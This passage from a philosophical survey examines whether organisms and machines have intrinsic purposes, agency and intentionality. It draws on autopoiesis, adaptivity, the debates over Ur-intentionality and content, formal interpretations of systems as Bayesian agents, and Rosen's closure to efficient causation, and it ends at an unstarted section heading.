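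In "Life after Kant" (2002), Andreas Weber and Varela connected Jonas's idea with autopoiesis. Immanuel Kant had called an organism a natural purpose because its parts produce and maintain one another, as when a tree grows leaves that keep it alive. But he also thought that science may explain a whole only by its parts, and an organism seems to determine its parts as much as they determine it. He concluded that we have to judge organisms as if they had purposes, without claiming to explain them that way. Weber and Varela argued that organisms really do have purposes, because the theory of autopoiesis describes how a whole and its parts can produce each other through ordinary chemistry.

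Gambarotto and Mossio (2022), in *Enactivism and the Hegelian Stance on Intrinsic Purposiveness*, point out that artifacts and organisms both exist partly because of their effects. Knives exist because they cut, but explaining their existence this way also requires a maker who wanted something to cut with. An organism's activities maintain the organism itself, so the explanation doesn't require anyone outside it. Gambarotto and Mossio call the knife's purposiveness extrinsic and the organism's intrinsic. Intrinsic purposiveness does not require later events to cause earlier ones, as when a cell's present membrane keeps in the enzymes that will make its future membrane.

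The obvious difficulty is that nature has many loops, and some, such as the water cycle, have no purpose. Gambarotto and Mossio reply that external conditions are enough to determine the water cycle. An organism, by contrast, makes structures, such as membranes and enzymes, that channel the flow of matter and energy through it. These structures depend on each other for their upkeep, and the organism could not exist without the channelling.

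This difference is real, and biologists can look for it without first deciding whether organisms have purposes. It is harder to say whether the difference amounts to having a purpose. Barrett asks whether Weber and Varela brought genuine teleology back into biology or only found a more sophisticated way to explain its appearance. He also asks whether a purely "proscriptive" norm is enough. The need to survive rules out whatever is fatal, but it does not determine which of the many survivable things an organism should do.

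Many biologists would explain purposes by evolution instead. On their view, saying that hearts are for pumping blood is shorthand for saying that ancestors whose hearts pumped better left more descendants. Gambarotto and Mossio object that natural selection requires organisms that are already struggling to exist, so it cannot be the source of all purposiveness. A bacterium that a chemist assembled from scratch would have needs from the first moment but no ancestors, so it would have purposes on the self-maintenance view but not on the evolutionary one. The same would be true of an artificial system that maintained itself.

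### Why staying alive is not enough

Di Paolo thought that Weber and Varela had been too quick to infer purposes from autopoiesis. In "Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency" (2005), he argued that autopoiesis is all or nothing. A starving bacterium is as autopoietic as a well-fed one until it dies. Autopoiesis therefore distinguishes living from dead, but it does not make one living state better than another, and it cannot account for illness or fatigue. A system that had survived only by luck would satisfy the definition as fully as one that took steps to survive.

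Di Paolo proposed adaptivity as a repair. Suppose *d* measures how far a bacterium's present state is from the nearest state in which its self-production would break down. Autopoiesis requires only that *d* be greater than zero. An adaptive system, at least when *d* is small, responds differently to a fall in *d* than to a rise, and its response to a fall tends to stop the fall. It can do this without calculating *d*, by responding to something that usually accompanies a change in *d*. For example, a drop in the sugar around a bacterium usually accompanies a risk of starvation. Di Paolo distinguishes adaptivity from mere robustness. A thick cell wall may protect a bacterium without responding to danger.

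An adaptive system can treat some conditions as better than others while it is still alive, which enactivists call sense-making. Thompson accepted the amendment in *Mind in Life* (2007). Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe the main developments in this branch of enactivism as extensions of the original theory of autopoiesis, "perhaps even departures" from it.

Paul Bourgine and John Stewart had already distinguished autopoiesis from cognition in a 2004 article, also called "Autopoiesis and Cognition". They call a system cognitive if its sensory inputs trigger actions that satisfy a viability constraint, meaning that the actions keep the system within workable limits. By this definition, a system that produces itself but never senses or acts on anything is autopoietic but not cognitive, while a robot could be cognitive without producing itself. They propose that a system with both properties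 is living.

Enactivists who have adopted adaptivity can agree about the first case, because they no longer consider autopoiesis sufficient. The robot is more of a problem for them, but they can reply that if engineers decided what counts as viable for the robot, staying viable is the engineers' goal, and only some kind of self-maintenance could make it the robot's own. Bourgine and Stewart's definition does not specify where the constraint has to come from. It shows that one can study cognition without autopoiesis, but not that a cognitive robot has goals of its own.

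### Three conditions for agency

Roboticists and computer scientists had been using the word "agent" freely. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence applies it to anything that can be viewed as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors, including a thermostat. Barandiaran and colleagues wanted a definition that did not depend on how anyone views the system, so they proposed three conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient.

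The *individuality* condition requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. Gas in a tank fails this condition because the tank holds it together. A desk, a lamp and a pen also fail, since they make up a workplace only because somebody works there. Barandiaran and colleagues think that robots usually count as single things for similarly weak reasons, namely that their parts are attached to each other and a designer finds the whole useful. They also argue that if an observer had to draw the boundary around every agent, another observer would have to draw a boundary around that observer, and so on without end. This regress suggests that some things must be individuals without anyone's help, but it does not establish that bacteria are among them. Jonas had already written that an organism's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject", which is very close to the distinction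 between intrinsic and derived intentionality.

*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is an active source of its interactions with its surroundings. This is surprisingly hard to define. It cannot mean that the system supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it. Nor can it simply mean that changes in the system predict changes in its surroundings. A person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move in almost the same way, and except for a split second there may be no statistical difference to find. Barandiaran and colleagues settle for something weaker, which they write as

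dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q.

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they interact. The first two equations are symmetrical because the system and its environment affect each other. The third describes how the system changes some of the conditions in Q over an interval T. The diver's muscles end her contact with the rock, and gravity then causes nearly all of her motion. A system satisfies the condition if it makes such changes systematically and repeatedly, though not necessarily all the time. A cell that takes in water by passive osmosis does not satisfy it. Neither does a kitten whose mother pulls it closer to keep it warm, even though the kitten benefits.

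The *normativity* condition requires a system to regulate its interactions by norms of its own. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they are not her actions, because they are not regulated by any norm that she or her body sets. A system must also be able to violate its norms, so the laws of nature are not norms for planets, which cannot fail to follow them.

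A bacterium in a sugar gradient meets all three conditions, according to Barandiaran and colleagues. It produces its own membrane and the rest of its organization, so it is an individual. It uses energy from its own metabolism to change how its flagella rotate, which changes its course through the water. And it regulates its swimming in relation to the processes that keep it alive. They specify a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. This matters because they say elsewhere that a subsystem which regulates by a fixed rule, whatever the state of the whole, acts on the agent as an external constraint. A bacterium that climbed every sugar gradient, whether or not it could use the sugar, would therefore be a much worse example. Only experiments can show how far real bacteria behave this way.

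A biologist sees a sugar gradient spread out in space, but the bacterium is affected only by a concentration that rises or falls over time, and it cannot detect its own change of position. In Maturana's terms, the spatial layout belongs to the observer's environment rather than to the bacterium's niche.

Barandiaran and colleagues use the three conditions to define an agent as an autonomous organization that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. They use "autonomous" to mean both operationally closed and precarious. They call a change in the coupling adaptive if it contributes to maintaining some of the system's processes. This condition is weaker than Di Paolo's 2005 requirement because it does not mention detecting a drift towards the limits of viability.

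The individuality condition may be less independent of observers than it looks. Tomczyk discusses an objection by Fred Cummins, who returns to the cat and her kitten. If an observer counts them as one system, the kitten's movement has its source inside that system, and the family seems to meet all three conditions. Tomczyk accepts that observers with different interests can pick out different systems. But Barandiaran and colleagues have a partial answer, since their definition is based on which processes depend on which. The kitten would die without its mother, but she could live without it, so most of the dependence runs one way. (Her milk is an exception, as it dries up if nothing suckles.) The criterion leaves some cases open, but it limits where an observer can draw the boundary.

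### Purposes or descriptions of purposes

In *Living Systems*, Villalobos and Ward (2015) defend Maturana's position. They start by remarking that nobody thinks a candle flame values oxygen or burns wax to preserve itself, and ask why we should talk about organisms differently.

Their main argument concerns the loop between perception and movement. A bacterium's movement affects what it senses, which in turn affects how it moves. Thompson agrees with Maurice Merleau-Ponty, the French phenomenologist, that such a loop has no beginning or end except where an observer chooses to put one. Villalobos and Ward add that something with no beginning or end has no direction. If an organism is directed at its surroundings, its closed sensorimotor loop therefore cannot be the reason. They suggest that we see organisms as directed at the environment because we, as observers, are in the environmental part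 of the loop.

Responding to some things and not to others does not by itself give an organism a direction, because a flame and a mug of tea do this too. The flame needs oxygen, but argon makes no difference to it. The water in the mug takes up material from the tea leaves but not from the bag. Villalobos and Ward say that if neither a closed loop nor a selective response gives a system a direction, enactivists must explain why the two together should.

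They also deny that self-determination separates organisms from machines. Thompson contrasts a cell, which determines itself, with a cash machine, which people determine from outside. Maturana would say that pressing a button only triggers the machine's response, and that the machine's own structure determines what the response is. On this view, a tape recorder is as self-determining as a cell. Thompson could reply that he means a cell's activity maintains the organization from which it arises, whereas playing tapes does not maintain a tape recorder.

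The argument from the circle is convincing within its scope, but Villalobos and Ward set aside adaptivity and sense-making, which enactivists would now appeal to. Even without these, precariousness makes one part of the loop different from the rest. If the bacterium stops swimming and feeding, it decays but the sugar does not. This difference does not depend on the observer's point of view, though it is not enough to show that the bacterium aims at anything.

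The candle flame is a more serious objection, because a flame is precarious too. Its heat melts and vaporizes the wax it burns and draws in fresh air, and all of this stops if the burning stops. Gambarotto and Mossio could point out that the flame does not make the wick, which does much of the channelling. An enactivist could also say that a flame is not adaptive, because when it runs short of oxygen it burns lower but does nothing to get more. Tomczyk mentions Howard Pattee's proposal that an autonomous system must be able to select between alternatives. That distinguishes bacteria from flames only if selecting is more than having a mechanism that reacts differently to different inputs, and Maturana's followers would deny that it is.

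Villalobos (2014), in *The Biological Roots of Cognition and the Social Origins of Mind*, calls his position strict naturalism. He argues that if science does not treat rivers and stars as agents or as subject to norms, it should not treat organisms that way either. Evidence that bacteria are adaptive would not change his mind, because he does not deny that organisms are adaptive. Following the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, he takes them to be deterministic systems that look purposeful because they are stable in complicated ways.

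The comparison with rivers does not prove much as it stands. Rivers also lack immune systems, yet biologists readily ascribe them to animals. The question is whether animals have purposes literally, as they have immune systems, or only figuratively, as a dry lawn has thirst. Determinism does not settle this, because a fully determined process can still fail to keep a system alive.

Villalobos and Ward think that enactivists reach their view through a different argument. We know from our own experience what it is to be alive, and we experience ourselves as having purposes. Other organisms are alive too, so we shouldn't assume that they have none. In a later article, "Lived Experience and Cognitive Science" (2016), they trace this reasoning to Jonas and object that it is anthropomorphic, which they say Jonas himself recognized. Jonas's answer was that human beings evolved from other organisms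 and are the only living things we know from the inside, so it is arbitrary to rule out in advance that other organisms share anything of what we find there. This seems reasonable for dogs but is less persuasive for bacteria, because purposes might have appeared only with nervous systems.

Gambarotto and Mossio say their account has nothing to do with anthropomorphism, and they seem to be right, since it refers only to structures that sustain each other. But then they cannot use human experience to show that a loop of such structures has a purpose. Enactivists must either defend the fourth premise without Jonas's appeal to experience or explain why that appeal applies to creatures so unlike us.

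Maturana's followers and the enactivists disagree about whether "running out of sugar is bad for the bacterium" states a further fact about the bacterium or is only a convenient description. They would still disagree even if they agreed on everything the bacterium does, which of its processes sustain which, and what would happen if the sugar ran out. Villalobos thinks the explanation is complete without saying that anything is bad for the bacterium.

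Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, defends the other view, that agency emerges from physical processes but is not reducible to them. He notes that a whispered word, carrying about a billionth of a joule, can send millions of people towards another country, whereas pushing them there would take at least a billion joules. He argues that we need reasons, or at least goals and norms, to explain the difference. But a small sound can also start an avalanche, and pressing the button on one of Maturana's machines takes far less energy than the machine then uses. The gap in energy shows that the movement draws on resources inside the people. A further argument is needed to show that norms help explain how people use those resources.

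### Does the system have to be alive?

The six premises leave open whether only living things satisfy them. Barandiaran and colleagues think a system need not be alive to be an agent, though being alive is sufficient, at least in conditions that call for regulation. Their definition requires a network of processes that sustain each other, and these can be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity, sensorimotor loops or social habits.

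A system has *sensorimotor autonomy* if its ways of perceiving and acting form such a network. Habits are the easiest example. Someone who smokes whenever she drinks coffee strengthens the habit with every cigarette. The coffee prompts the cigarette, and perhaps wanting a cigarette prompts her to make coffee. The habit is precarious because it would fade if she stopped, but she can lose it and remain in good health. Enactivists can use this idea to explain why people and animals have so many goals that don't help them survive, including some that shorten their lives.

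The idea also makes it rather easy for something to have norms. If whatever sustains a habit is good for the habit, then a cigarette is good for the habit of smoking, which is an odd conclusion given that it is bad for the smoker. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that an agent must also regulate its interactions with its surroundings, which a single habit hardly does. A network of habits might do so, as when a smoker finds the café closed and rearranges her morning to have her coffee and cigarette elsewhere. But it is difficult to say whether the habits or the living person rearranged the morning. Every natural network of habits belongs to an animal with a metabolism, so we cannot learn from observing animals whether habits could support norms by themselves.

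A robot might develop habits that sustain each other and that it acts to protect, even though its motors and casing came from a factory and would survive if the habits disappeared. If Jonas is right that concern begins with metabolism, nothing is at stake for such a robot. Under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, something can be at stake for it, provided that the habits are precarious and the robot's regulation of its behavior helps to maintain them.

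Tomczyk argues that an autonomous agent need not be alive. Her examples are groups of people and the combination of a person with a device she thinks with, such as a smartphone. The combination is not an organism, but Tomczyk thinks it sets its own boundary, acts on its surroundings and pursues something of value to it. She admits that it meets these conditions only because one of its parts is alive. Her examples therefore show at most that the whole need not be alive, not that an agent could exist without any living part. It is also doubtful whether the person and her phone form a precarious network, since the phone runs down if she stops charging it but she can survive without the phone.

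Tomczyk leaves wholly artificial systems for separate treatment, but she suggests what an autonomous one would be like. Its designers could not have specified it fully and would have had to leave it considerable room to produce and maintain itself. She thinks that such a system, if anyone ever builds one, will be functionally indistinguishable from a living organism but not biologically alive. Whether it would be alive depends partly on the definition, since by Maturana and Varela's standard an artificial system that produced its own components and boundary would be alive. By that standard, a system could be autonomous without being alive only if it maintained some other kind of network, such as a network of habits, while people looked after its hardware.

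## Whether having goals amounts to intentionality

Suppose enactivists are right that running out of sugar is bad for a bacterium whether or not anybody says so. The bacterium then has a goal of its own, but it doesn't immediately follow that its swimming is *about* sugar in the way a belief can be about icebergs. Thompson and Di Paolo think pursuing such a goal is already a simple form of intentionality. Hutto and Myin agree that the bacterium is directed at something but deny that anything in it has content. Katerina Abramova and Mario Villalobos think observers supply even the directedness. Ruth Millikan's and Mark Bickhard's theories allow quite simple creatures to have content, but neither theory derives that content from autopoiesis.

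### From needs to aboutness

Thompson, like Varela, holds that sugar becomes food for a bacterium because the bacterium needs it to stay alive. Abramova and Villalobos (2015) summarize his reasoning in *The Apparent (Ur-)Intentionality of Living Beings and the Game of Content* before criticizing it. On his view, the bacterium can ingest sucrose but not, say, sodium chloride, so part of the world becomes meaningful to it, and its behaviour can target that part.

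There is a serious case for calling this intentionality. A hungry bacterium, like a person who wants something, is directed at a situation that does not yet exist, and both can fail to get what they are after. The bacterium's need is also more specific than its receptors. If a substance fits the sugar receptors but has no food value, the bacterium will swim towards it just as readily as towards sugar. Enactivists can still say that it was after food and didn't get any, because only food would meet the need that its swimming serves.

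The bacterium also seems to lack a further feature of ordinary intentionality, which is that people hope for things under particular descriptions, as with Jones and the Mad Strangler. A bacterium that seeks sucrose seeks it however we describe it. Its need does not settle whether it is after sucrose, energy, or its own survival, and nothing it does depends on the answer. Enactivists can reasonably reply that thinking of things under descriptions evolved much later. But this leaves them with a kind of directedness that is thinner than a belief's, and they must still explain where the rest comes from.

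### The hard problem of content

Cognitive scientists often explain how a frog catches flies by saying that a state of its visual system carries the information that a fly is there. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), Hutto and Myin ask how such a state could come to have content if we allow ourselves only what natural science provides. They call this the hard problem of content. Science does provide a notion of information, but it is covariation, the tendency of two things to occur together. If *F* is the state of the frog's visual system, then *F* carries information about flies when

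P(fly | F) > P(fly),

that is, when flies are more likely given *F* than they are in general. There is a long way from this inequality to the claim that *F* *says* there is a fly.

Covariation is symmetrical. If F is the state of the frog, then P(fly | F) > P(fly) exactly when P(F | fly) > P(F), so the fly carries information about the frog's state as much as the other way round. But nobody thinks that a fly is about a frog. Hutto accepts that covariation is symmetrical, as it also is between a tree's rings and its age.

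Covariation also does not account for falsehood. Suppose that flies were present on 95 of the 100 occasions when *F* has occurred, and that a pebble now triggers it. The proportion drops to 95 in 101, which weakens the correlation slightly but does not make *F* false. For *F* to be false on this occasion, it must have a truth condition, some C such that *F* is correct when C holds and incorrect when it does not. We cannot find C by looking for whatever *F* covaries with most closely, because that is probably a small dark moving thing, or a pattern on the frog's retina, and then *F* would be correct when the pebble triggers it.

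Truth conditions therefore have to come from something other than covariation. Hutto and Glenda Satne, in "The Natural Origins of Content" (2014), think that they come with language and shared social practices. Frogs, on their view, have "Ur-intentionality" (the German prefix means original or primitive), which is directedness without truth conditions. Ancestral frogs that snapped at small dark moving things ate flies and survived, so frogs today target flies. The directedness belongs to the behaviour of the whole frog, not to a sign inside it, and the target is the same however anyone describes it.

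One might object that this already gives us C, since something has gone wrong when a frog that targets flies gets a pebble, and we could say that *F* was false. Hutto and Satne can answer that failing is not the same as being false. A hand that reaches for a cup and misses has failed, but it hasn't asserted anything. This example is not decisive, because a defender of content would say that the hand missed because the person misjudged where the cup was.

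A post on Hutto and Myin's later book, *Evolving Enactivism*, draws on work by the philosopher F. C. Fulda to argue that animals, as adaptive agents, could do something between representing the world and responding to it slavishly. This allows for Ur-intentionality but doesn't explain how it arises. *The Emergence of Ur-Intentionality* (Heras Escribano and Martínez Moreno, 2024) addresses that question using ecological psychology, which studies perception as contact with opportunities for action.

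Hutto and Thompson disagree partly about words. Neither believes that a bacterium contains representations, but Thompson is willing to speak of meaning where Hutto would probably speak only of directedness. They also differ about where the directedness comes from. If a chemist assembled a bacterium from scratch, it would have needs but no ancestors, and it would be directed at sugar on Thompson's account but not on Hutto and Satne's.

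### Content from selection or from anticipation

Millikan thinks natural selection can explain more than Hutto allows. In her theory, a representation's content depends on what selection favoured it for doing in the ancestors of the organisms that use it. *F* helped ancestral frogs survive when there was something to eat, so its truth condition is roughly that there is food in front of the frog. We can therefore say, as we could not in Maturana's terms, that a frog that snaps at a pebble has a false representation, whatever a zoologist expected of it.

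Hutto and Satne object that selection does not distinguish between descriptions of the same thing. The flies that ancestral frogs caught were also small dark things and frog food. A defender of Millikan could answer that frogs benefited because flies were nutritious, not because they were dark. This narrows down the content, but it is still hard to choose between "fly" and "frog food".

Robert Cummins and his co-authors raised a different problem in 2006. If a state means "fly" only because selection favoured it for carrying that message, the state seems to have carried the message before selection could favour it. Hutto has credited Thompson's approach with avoiding this circularity, because it holds that significance appears together with the organism's activity. Millikan's supporters can perhaps avoid it too, by saying that selection acted on a useful correlation, which became a message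 only as a result.

This theory does not require a thing with content to produce itself. A part that somebody else builds could acquire a selected function if copies of it spread because of what earlier copies did. On the same theory, the chemist's bacterium would represent nothing, even though it would produce itself.

In *Inter- and En- activism*, Bickhard (2016) seeks an account of content that does not depend on history. The paper starts from two ways in which a process can be stable. An atom lasts in isolation and stays as it is unless enough energy strikes it. A candle flame is far from thermodynamic equilibrium and goes out if nothing maintains that condition, so whatever helps to maintain it is functional for the flame. The flame helps to maintain the condition itself, but it has no other process to switch to when the wax runs low. A bacterium can switch between processes, swimming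 while the sugar concentration rises and tumbling when it falls.

More complex agents have more options, so they need something that indicates which interactions are available. Bickhard's example is that you can't open the fridge for a beer in the middle of a forest. Such indications can be wrong, and Bickhard concludes that they are true or false and are the most basic kind of representation. A frog that is set to snap and swallow has a false anticipation if the thing in front of it is a pebble. Bickhard shares the enactivists' objections to the idea that representations encode the world, but he thinks these objections rule out only one kind of representation and that the enactivists are wrong to reject the rest.

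The crucial step is to infer that an indication is false because it doesn't work. A key that doesn't fit a lock doesn't work either, but it isn't false. Bickhard can say that an agent, unlike a key, uses its indications to select what to do next, and that whether those indications succeed depends on how the world is. Hutto and Myin would presumably reply that this still only describes a way of failing.

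Bickhard's theory requires a system to be far from equilibrium, but not to make its own components and boundary. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) does build on self-production, and it uses Bickhard's work to clarify how anticipations can be wrong. The paper reserves "agency" for systems whose own organization produces anticipations that regulate how they interact with their surroundings. By this definition, a system can maintain itself and pursue goals without being an agent.

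Searle also ties intrinsic intentionality to biology, but unlike the enactivists, he does not attribute it to an organism's production of itself. He claims that brains cause mental states, much as stomachs digest food, and that running a program is not enough, just as a computer simulation of digestion doesn't digest anything. He also counts an unconscious state as intentional only if it could in principle become conscious. A bacterium produces itself but has no brain, so it presumably has no states that meet this condition.

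Searle allows that an artifact could have intentionality if it duplicated the relevant causal powers of brains. If its owner could switch such a device off for a year and restart it undamaged, Searle could still credit it with thoughts, but enactivists would object that it isn't precarious and has nothing at stake. Searle's condition is difficult to apply because nobody knows which causal powers are relevant, whereas enactivists at least say what to look for.

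### Directedness as an appearance

Abramova and Villalobos aim their criticism at Hutto and Satne, but most of it applies to Thompson too. They begin with the fact that organisms respond to some things and not others. Water is selective in this sense, since it mixes with wine but not oil. Enactivists would say that the water loses its identity when it mixes, while a bacterium keeps its own. But a metal bowl that rusts reacts selectively with moist air and remains a bowl. Enactivists might reply that the bowl does nothing to preserve itself, but in a candle flame or a star, reactions sustain further reactions. Abramova and Villalobos conclude that Hutto and Satne must either accept that stars have Ur-intentionality or explain why it starts with organisms.

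They then use Ashby's ideas to explain why organisms *look* directed. A pendulum released from either side returns to the centre, and Ashby imagined a medieval scientist who would say that it seeks the centre. Every stable system gives this impression to some degree, and more complicated kinds of stability make it stronger. A thermostat uses feedback to keep one variable steady, and a greenhouse three or four. An animal keeps many variables steady at once, and correcting one often disturbs the others. It also has second-order feedback, in which one mechanism changes how another works. When an animal runs short of water, for example, such mechanisms change its behaviour until something it does restores the level. Ashby built a fairly simple electromagnetic device, the homeostat, that also had second-order feedback, but unlike an animal it did not disintegrate when it lost its energy supply.

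When a thirsty animal gets up, walks to the kitchen and drinks, an observer sees it acting for a purpose. Abramova and Villalobos compare this purpose to the sun's movement around the earth, which people naturally see but astronomers do not use to explain the length of the day. They reject the idea that an organism's senses and movements are directed at the world because, as Villalobos argued with Ward, a closed loop has no beginning or end.

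The comparison with the sun supports Abramova and Villalobos's argument less than it seems to. The sun's orbit around the earth is an illusion because the earth's rotation explains what we see and the sun does not go round the earth. But the animal could have layers of feedback and also really have the goal of drinking. Many people would say that the feedback is how it comes to have the goal. They still need to argue that a real goal would have to be something beyond the mechanism. Abramova and Villalobos also remark that living beings seem to be the only things in nature that combine this complex stability with being far from equilibrium. An enactivist could use that combination to draw the line Abramova and Villalobos asked for.

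Treating directedness as something an observer attributes raises another difficulty, because the observer's attributions are themselves about something. Abramova and Villalobos reply that content and intentionality belong to language, which develops when organisms repeatedly trigger changes in one another. In his thesis, Villalobos adds the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's approach and suggests that a private mind emerges when people internalize language. He calls this part of his account exploratory.

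### One machine, two sets of beliefs

Simon McGregor, Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and colleagues have worked out mathematically when an observer can consistently treat a physical system as if it were an agent with beliefs and goals. Their work on "as-if agency" is inspired by Dennett's intentional stance, and they leave open whether a true agent needs anything more.

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, define an interpretation as a map from a machine's physical states to beliefs, expressed as probabilities. An interpretation is consistent if these beliefs change according to Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Whenever an input moves the machine into a new state, the belief assigned to that state must be the one a reasoner would reach by using Bayes' rule to update the old belief.

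One of their examples is a machine that keeps two tallies. Its state is a pair of numbers (i, j), which we can start at (1, 1). Each input of "heads" adds one to i, and each input of "tails" adds one to j. We can interpret this machine as estimating the bias of a coin, starting with no preference for any bias over another. Its estimate of the chance of heads is then i/(i + j). But we can also interpret it as deciding between two coins, one that lands heads three quarters of the time and one that lands heads a quarter of the time. Each heads then triples the odds in favor of the first coin, and each tails divides them by three, so the odds are always 3^(i−j) to 1.

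| Input | State | First reading: estimated chance of heads | Second reading: confidence in the heads-heavy coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (1, 1) | 1/2 | 50% |
| heads | (2, 1) | 2/3 | 75% |
| heads | (3, 1) | 3/4 | 90% |
| tails | (3, 2) | 3/5 | 75% |
| heads | (4, 2) | 2/3 | 90% |

Both readings fit every step, but they attribute different beliefs to the machine. At the end, the first gives a 67% chance that the next toss will be heads, and the second gives 70%. The machine has the same opinion in states (3, 1) and (4, 2) on the second reading, but not on the first. The machine's workings do rule out some readings. It could not be deciding between these two coins if each heads made it *less* confident in the heads-heavy one, because that would violate Bayes' rule. If the inputs came from a child pressing two buttons instead of from a coin, the machine's beliefs would be consistent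 but wrong on either reading.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds goals and actions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical description of choosing actions to gain a reward without knowing all the facts. Biehl and Virgo call a system together with such an interpretation an agent, and they do not require the reward to exist physically. Suppose we attach to the two tallies a lamp that glows green when heads are ahead and red otherwise. The machine could be trying to predict the next toss or to name the coin, and the lamp shows the best guess in either case.

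McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) report in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every system can be interpreted as having beliefs and goals. The technical details are in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). For any deterministic behaviour, some combination of beliefs and a goal makes that behaviour the only optimal one. We can construct one by taking the system to believe that it will lose all chance of success unless it does exactly what it in fact does. Being interpretable in this way therefore does not distinguish agents from anything else. McGregor and colleagues admit that they cannot yet say what makes one interpretation better than another. They also point out that their method does not distinguish the belief that there are seven biscuits in a jar from the belief that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. The beliefs and goals they attribute to a system thus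 lack the same feature of ordinary intentionality that the bacterium's directedness seemed to lack.

### What is left for "intrinsic"

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, extend the approach to systems that regulate themselves. Let G be the set of pairs (x, y) that count as good, where x is a state of the system and y is a state of its surroundings. For a thermostat, these might be the pairs in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. The system is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set R that the system and its surroundings never leave once they are in it. When the system is in state x, an observer can then interpret it as believing that its surroundings are in one of the states y for which (x, y) belongs to R. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently and always imply that the goal is satisfied. The theorem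 applies even to a doorstop, though its beliefs never change because it has only one state.

The observer has to choose where the system ends, what belongs to G, and which R to use. According to Virgo and colleagues, none of these choices seems inherent to the system. They suggest, however, that enactivists might try to privilege one goal by defining G as all the states in which the system still exists.

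Whether a doorstop *really* has beliefs depends on a philosophical premise that the theorem does not supply. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes pure interpretationism, on which a system has a belief if it can be interpreted as having it, from supplemented interpretationism, which adds further conditions. Given the theorem, the pure version implies that doorstops have beliefs. Dennett adds the condition that talk of beliefs must explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact does. This condition excludes the doorstop, but applying it requires a measure of "better", which McGregor and colleagues say they lack. López-Díaz and Gershenson make a related complaint about accounts that attribute agency wherever an observer can identify a preferred state. They object that such accounts cannot distinguish norms that a system generates from norms that a user imposes on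 it.

Searle called intentionality intrinsic if it is genuine and does not depend on anyone else's use of the state. The two tallies show that the second condition is easy to satisfy and the first is not. Both readings of the machine are consistent regardless of who looks at it, but nothing in the machine makes one of them the right reading. Evidence that a system behaves as if it had beliefs and goals, however good, therefore cannot establish intrinsic intentionality by itself, because something also has to select one reading over the others.

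Self-maintenance might determine which goal a system has, but it would have to be precarious self-maintenance, since a doorstop also persists. The system's beliefs would still be undetermined, because different choices of R within the same G give different beliefs. A self-maintaining system could therefore have a goal of its own but no determinate content, which is close to what Hutto and Myin say about bacteria and frogs.

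A machine's history might also determine what it believes. Virgo and colleagues (2021) leave open the possibility that a designer's intention or natural selection favours one interpretation of a machine. But the content of its beliefs would then depend on something other than the machine as it is now. Two physically identical tallying machines could believe different things, just as Dennett's soft-drink machine went from detecting quarters to detecting balboas without any change inside it.

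## Formal arguments about self-production and computation

An observer can interpret almost anything as having beliefs and goals, so the mathematics of interpretation does not distinguish organisms from machines. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen thought the mathematics of self-production does distinguish them. In *Life Itself* (1991), he argued that organisms have a circular organization that no computer program can reproduce. If he is right and agency depends on that organization, then no program is an agent, however it behaves.

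Rosen used the Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, as his standard for what programs can do. In this model, a head moves along an unlimited tape and reads and writes symbols by fixed rules. No computer yet built can compute anything a Turing machine cannot, so faster hardware would not get around Rosen's argument.

### Rosen's three maps

Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, explain Rosen's reasoning before disputing his conclusion. If a function f turns a into b, the question "why b?" has two answers, "because of a" and "because of f". Rosen called a the material cause and f the efficient cause. When an enzyme breaks down sugar, the sugar is the material cause of the products and the enzyme is the efficient cause. We can then ask "why f?" In physics, f is usually a law of nature and there is nothing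 more to say, but in biology we can answer that the organism made the enzyme.

Rosen represented metabolism as B = f(A). A is the food and energy that enter the organism, f is the set of enzymes and other conditions that make the reactions happen, and B is the resulting network of products. Enzymes wear out, so something must keep making f from those products. Rosen called this second function repair and wrote it as f = Φ(B). But Φ needs a producer too, and so does whatever produces Φ, which threatens to go on forever. Rosen avoided the regress by letting B, which the system already makes, do this job. The result is three maps:

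B = f(A)

f = Φ(B)

Φ = B(f)

| Map | Rosen's name for its job | What it does | What produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | Metabolism | Turns A into B | Φ |
| Φ | Repair | Turns B into f | B |
| B | Replication | Turns f into Φ | f |

Rosen called such an arrangement a metabolism-repair system, or (M,R)-system. It is *closed to efficient causation* because the system itself produces each of its efficient causes. It is open to material causes, since A comes from outside. In *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010) restate closure in chemical terms as the requirement that an organism make its own catalysts. They regard this requirement as uncontroversial, but not the conclusions Rosen drew from it.

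The third map is the hardest to interpret biologically. Mossio and colleagues suggest that Φ corresponds roughly to nucleic acids such as DNA. A cell needs enzymes to make nucleic acids, but it does not make them *out of* enzymes, as Φ = B(f) would imply. Mossio and colleagues would prefer to let B act on any plausible raw materials.

Rosen counted a process as simulable only if a Turing machine could compute its result in a finite number of steps. He argued that in any such simulation, a part that plays two roles must appear as two separate states. In the loop, B is both a product and a producer. If we separate these roles, the B that produces Φ needs a producer of its own, which restarts the regress that the loop was meant to stop. Rosen concluded that closure to efficient causation has no computable model and that organisms are therefore not mechanisms.

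Juan Carlos Letelier and his co-workers argued in 2003 that autopoietic systems are a subset of (M,R)-systems. If they and Rosen are both right, no computer simulation has actually simulated autopoiesis.

### Three programs that write each other

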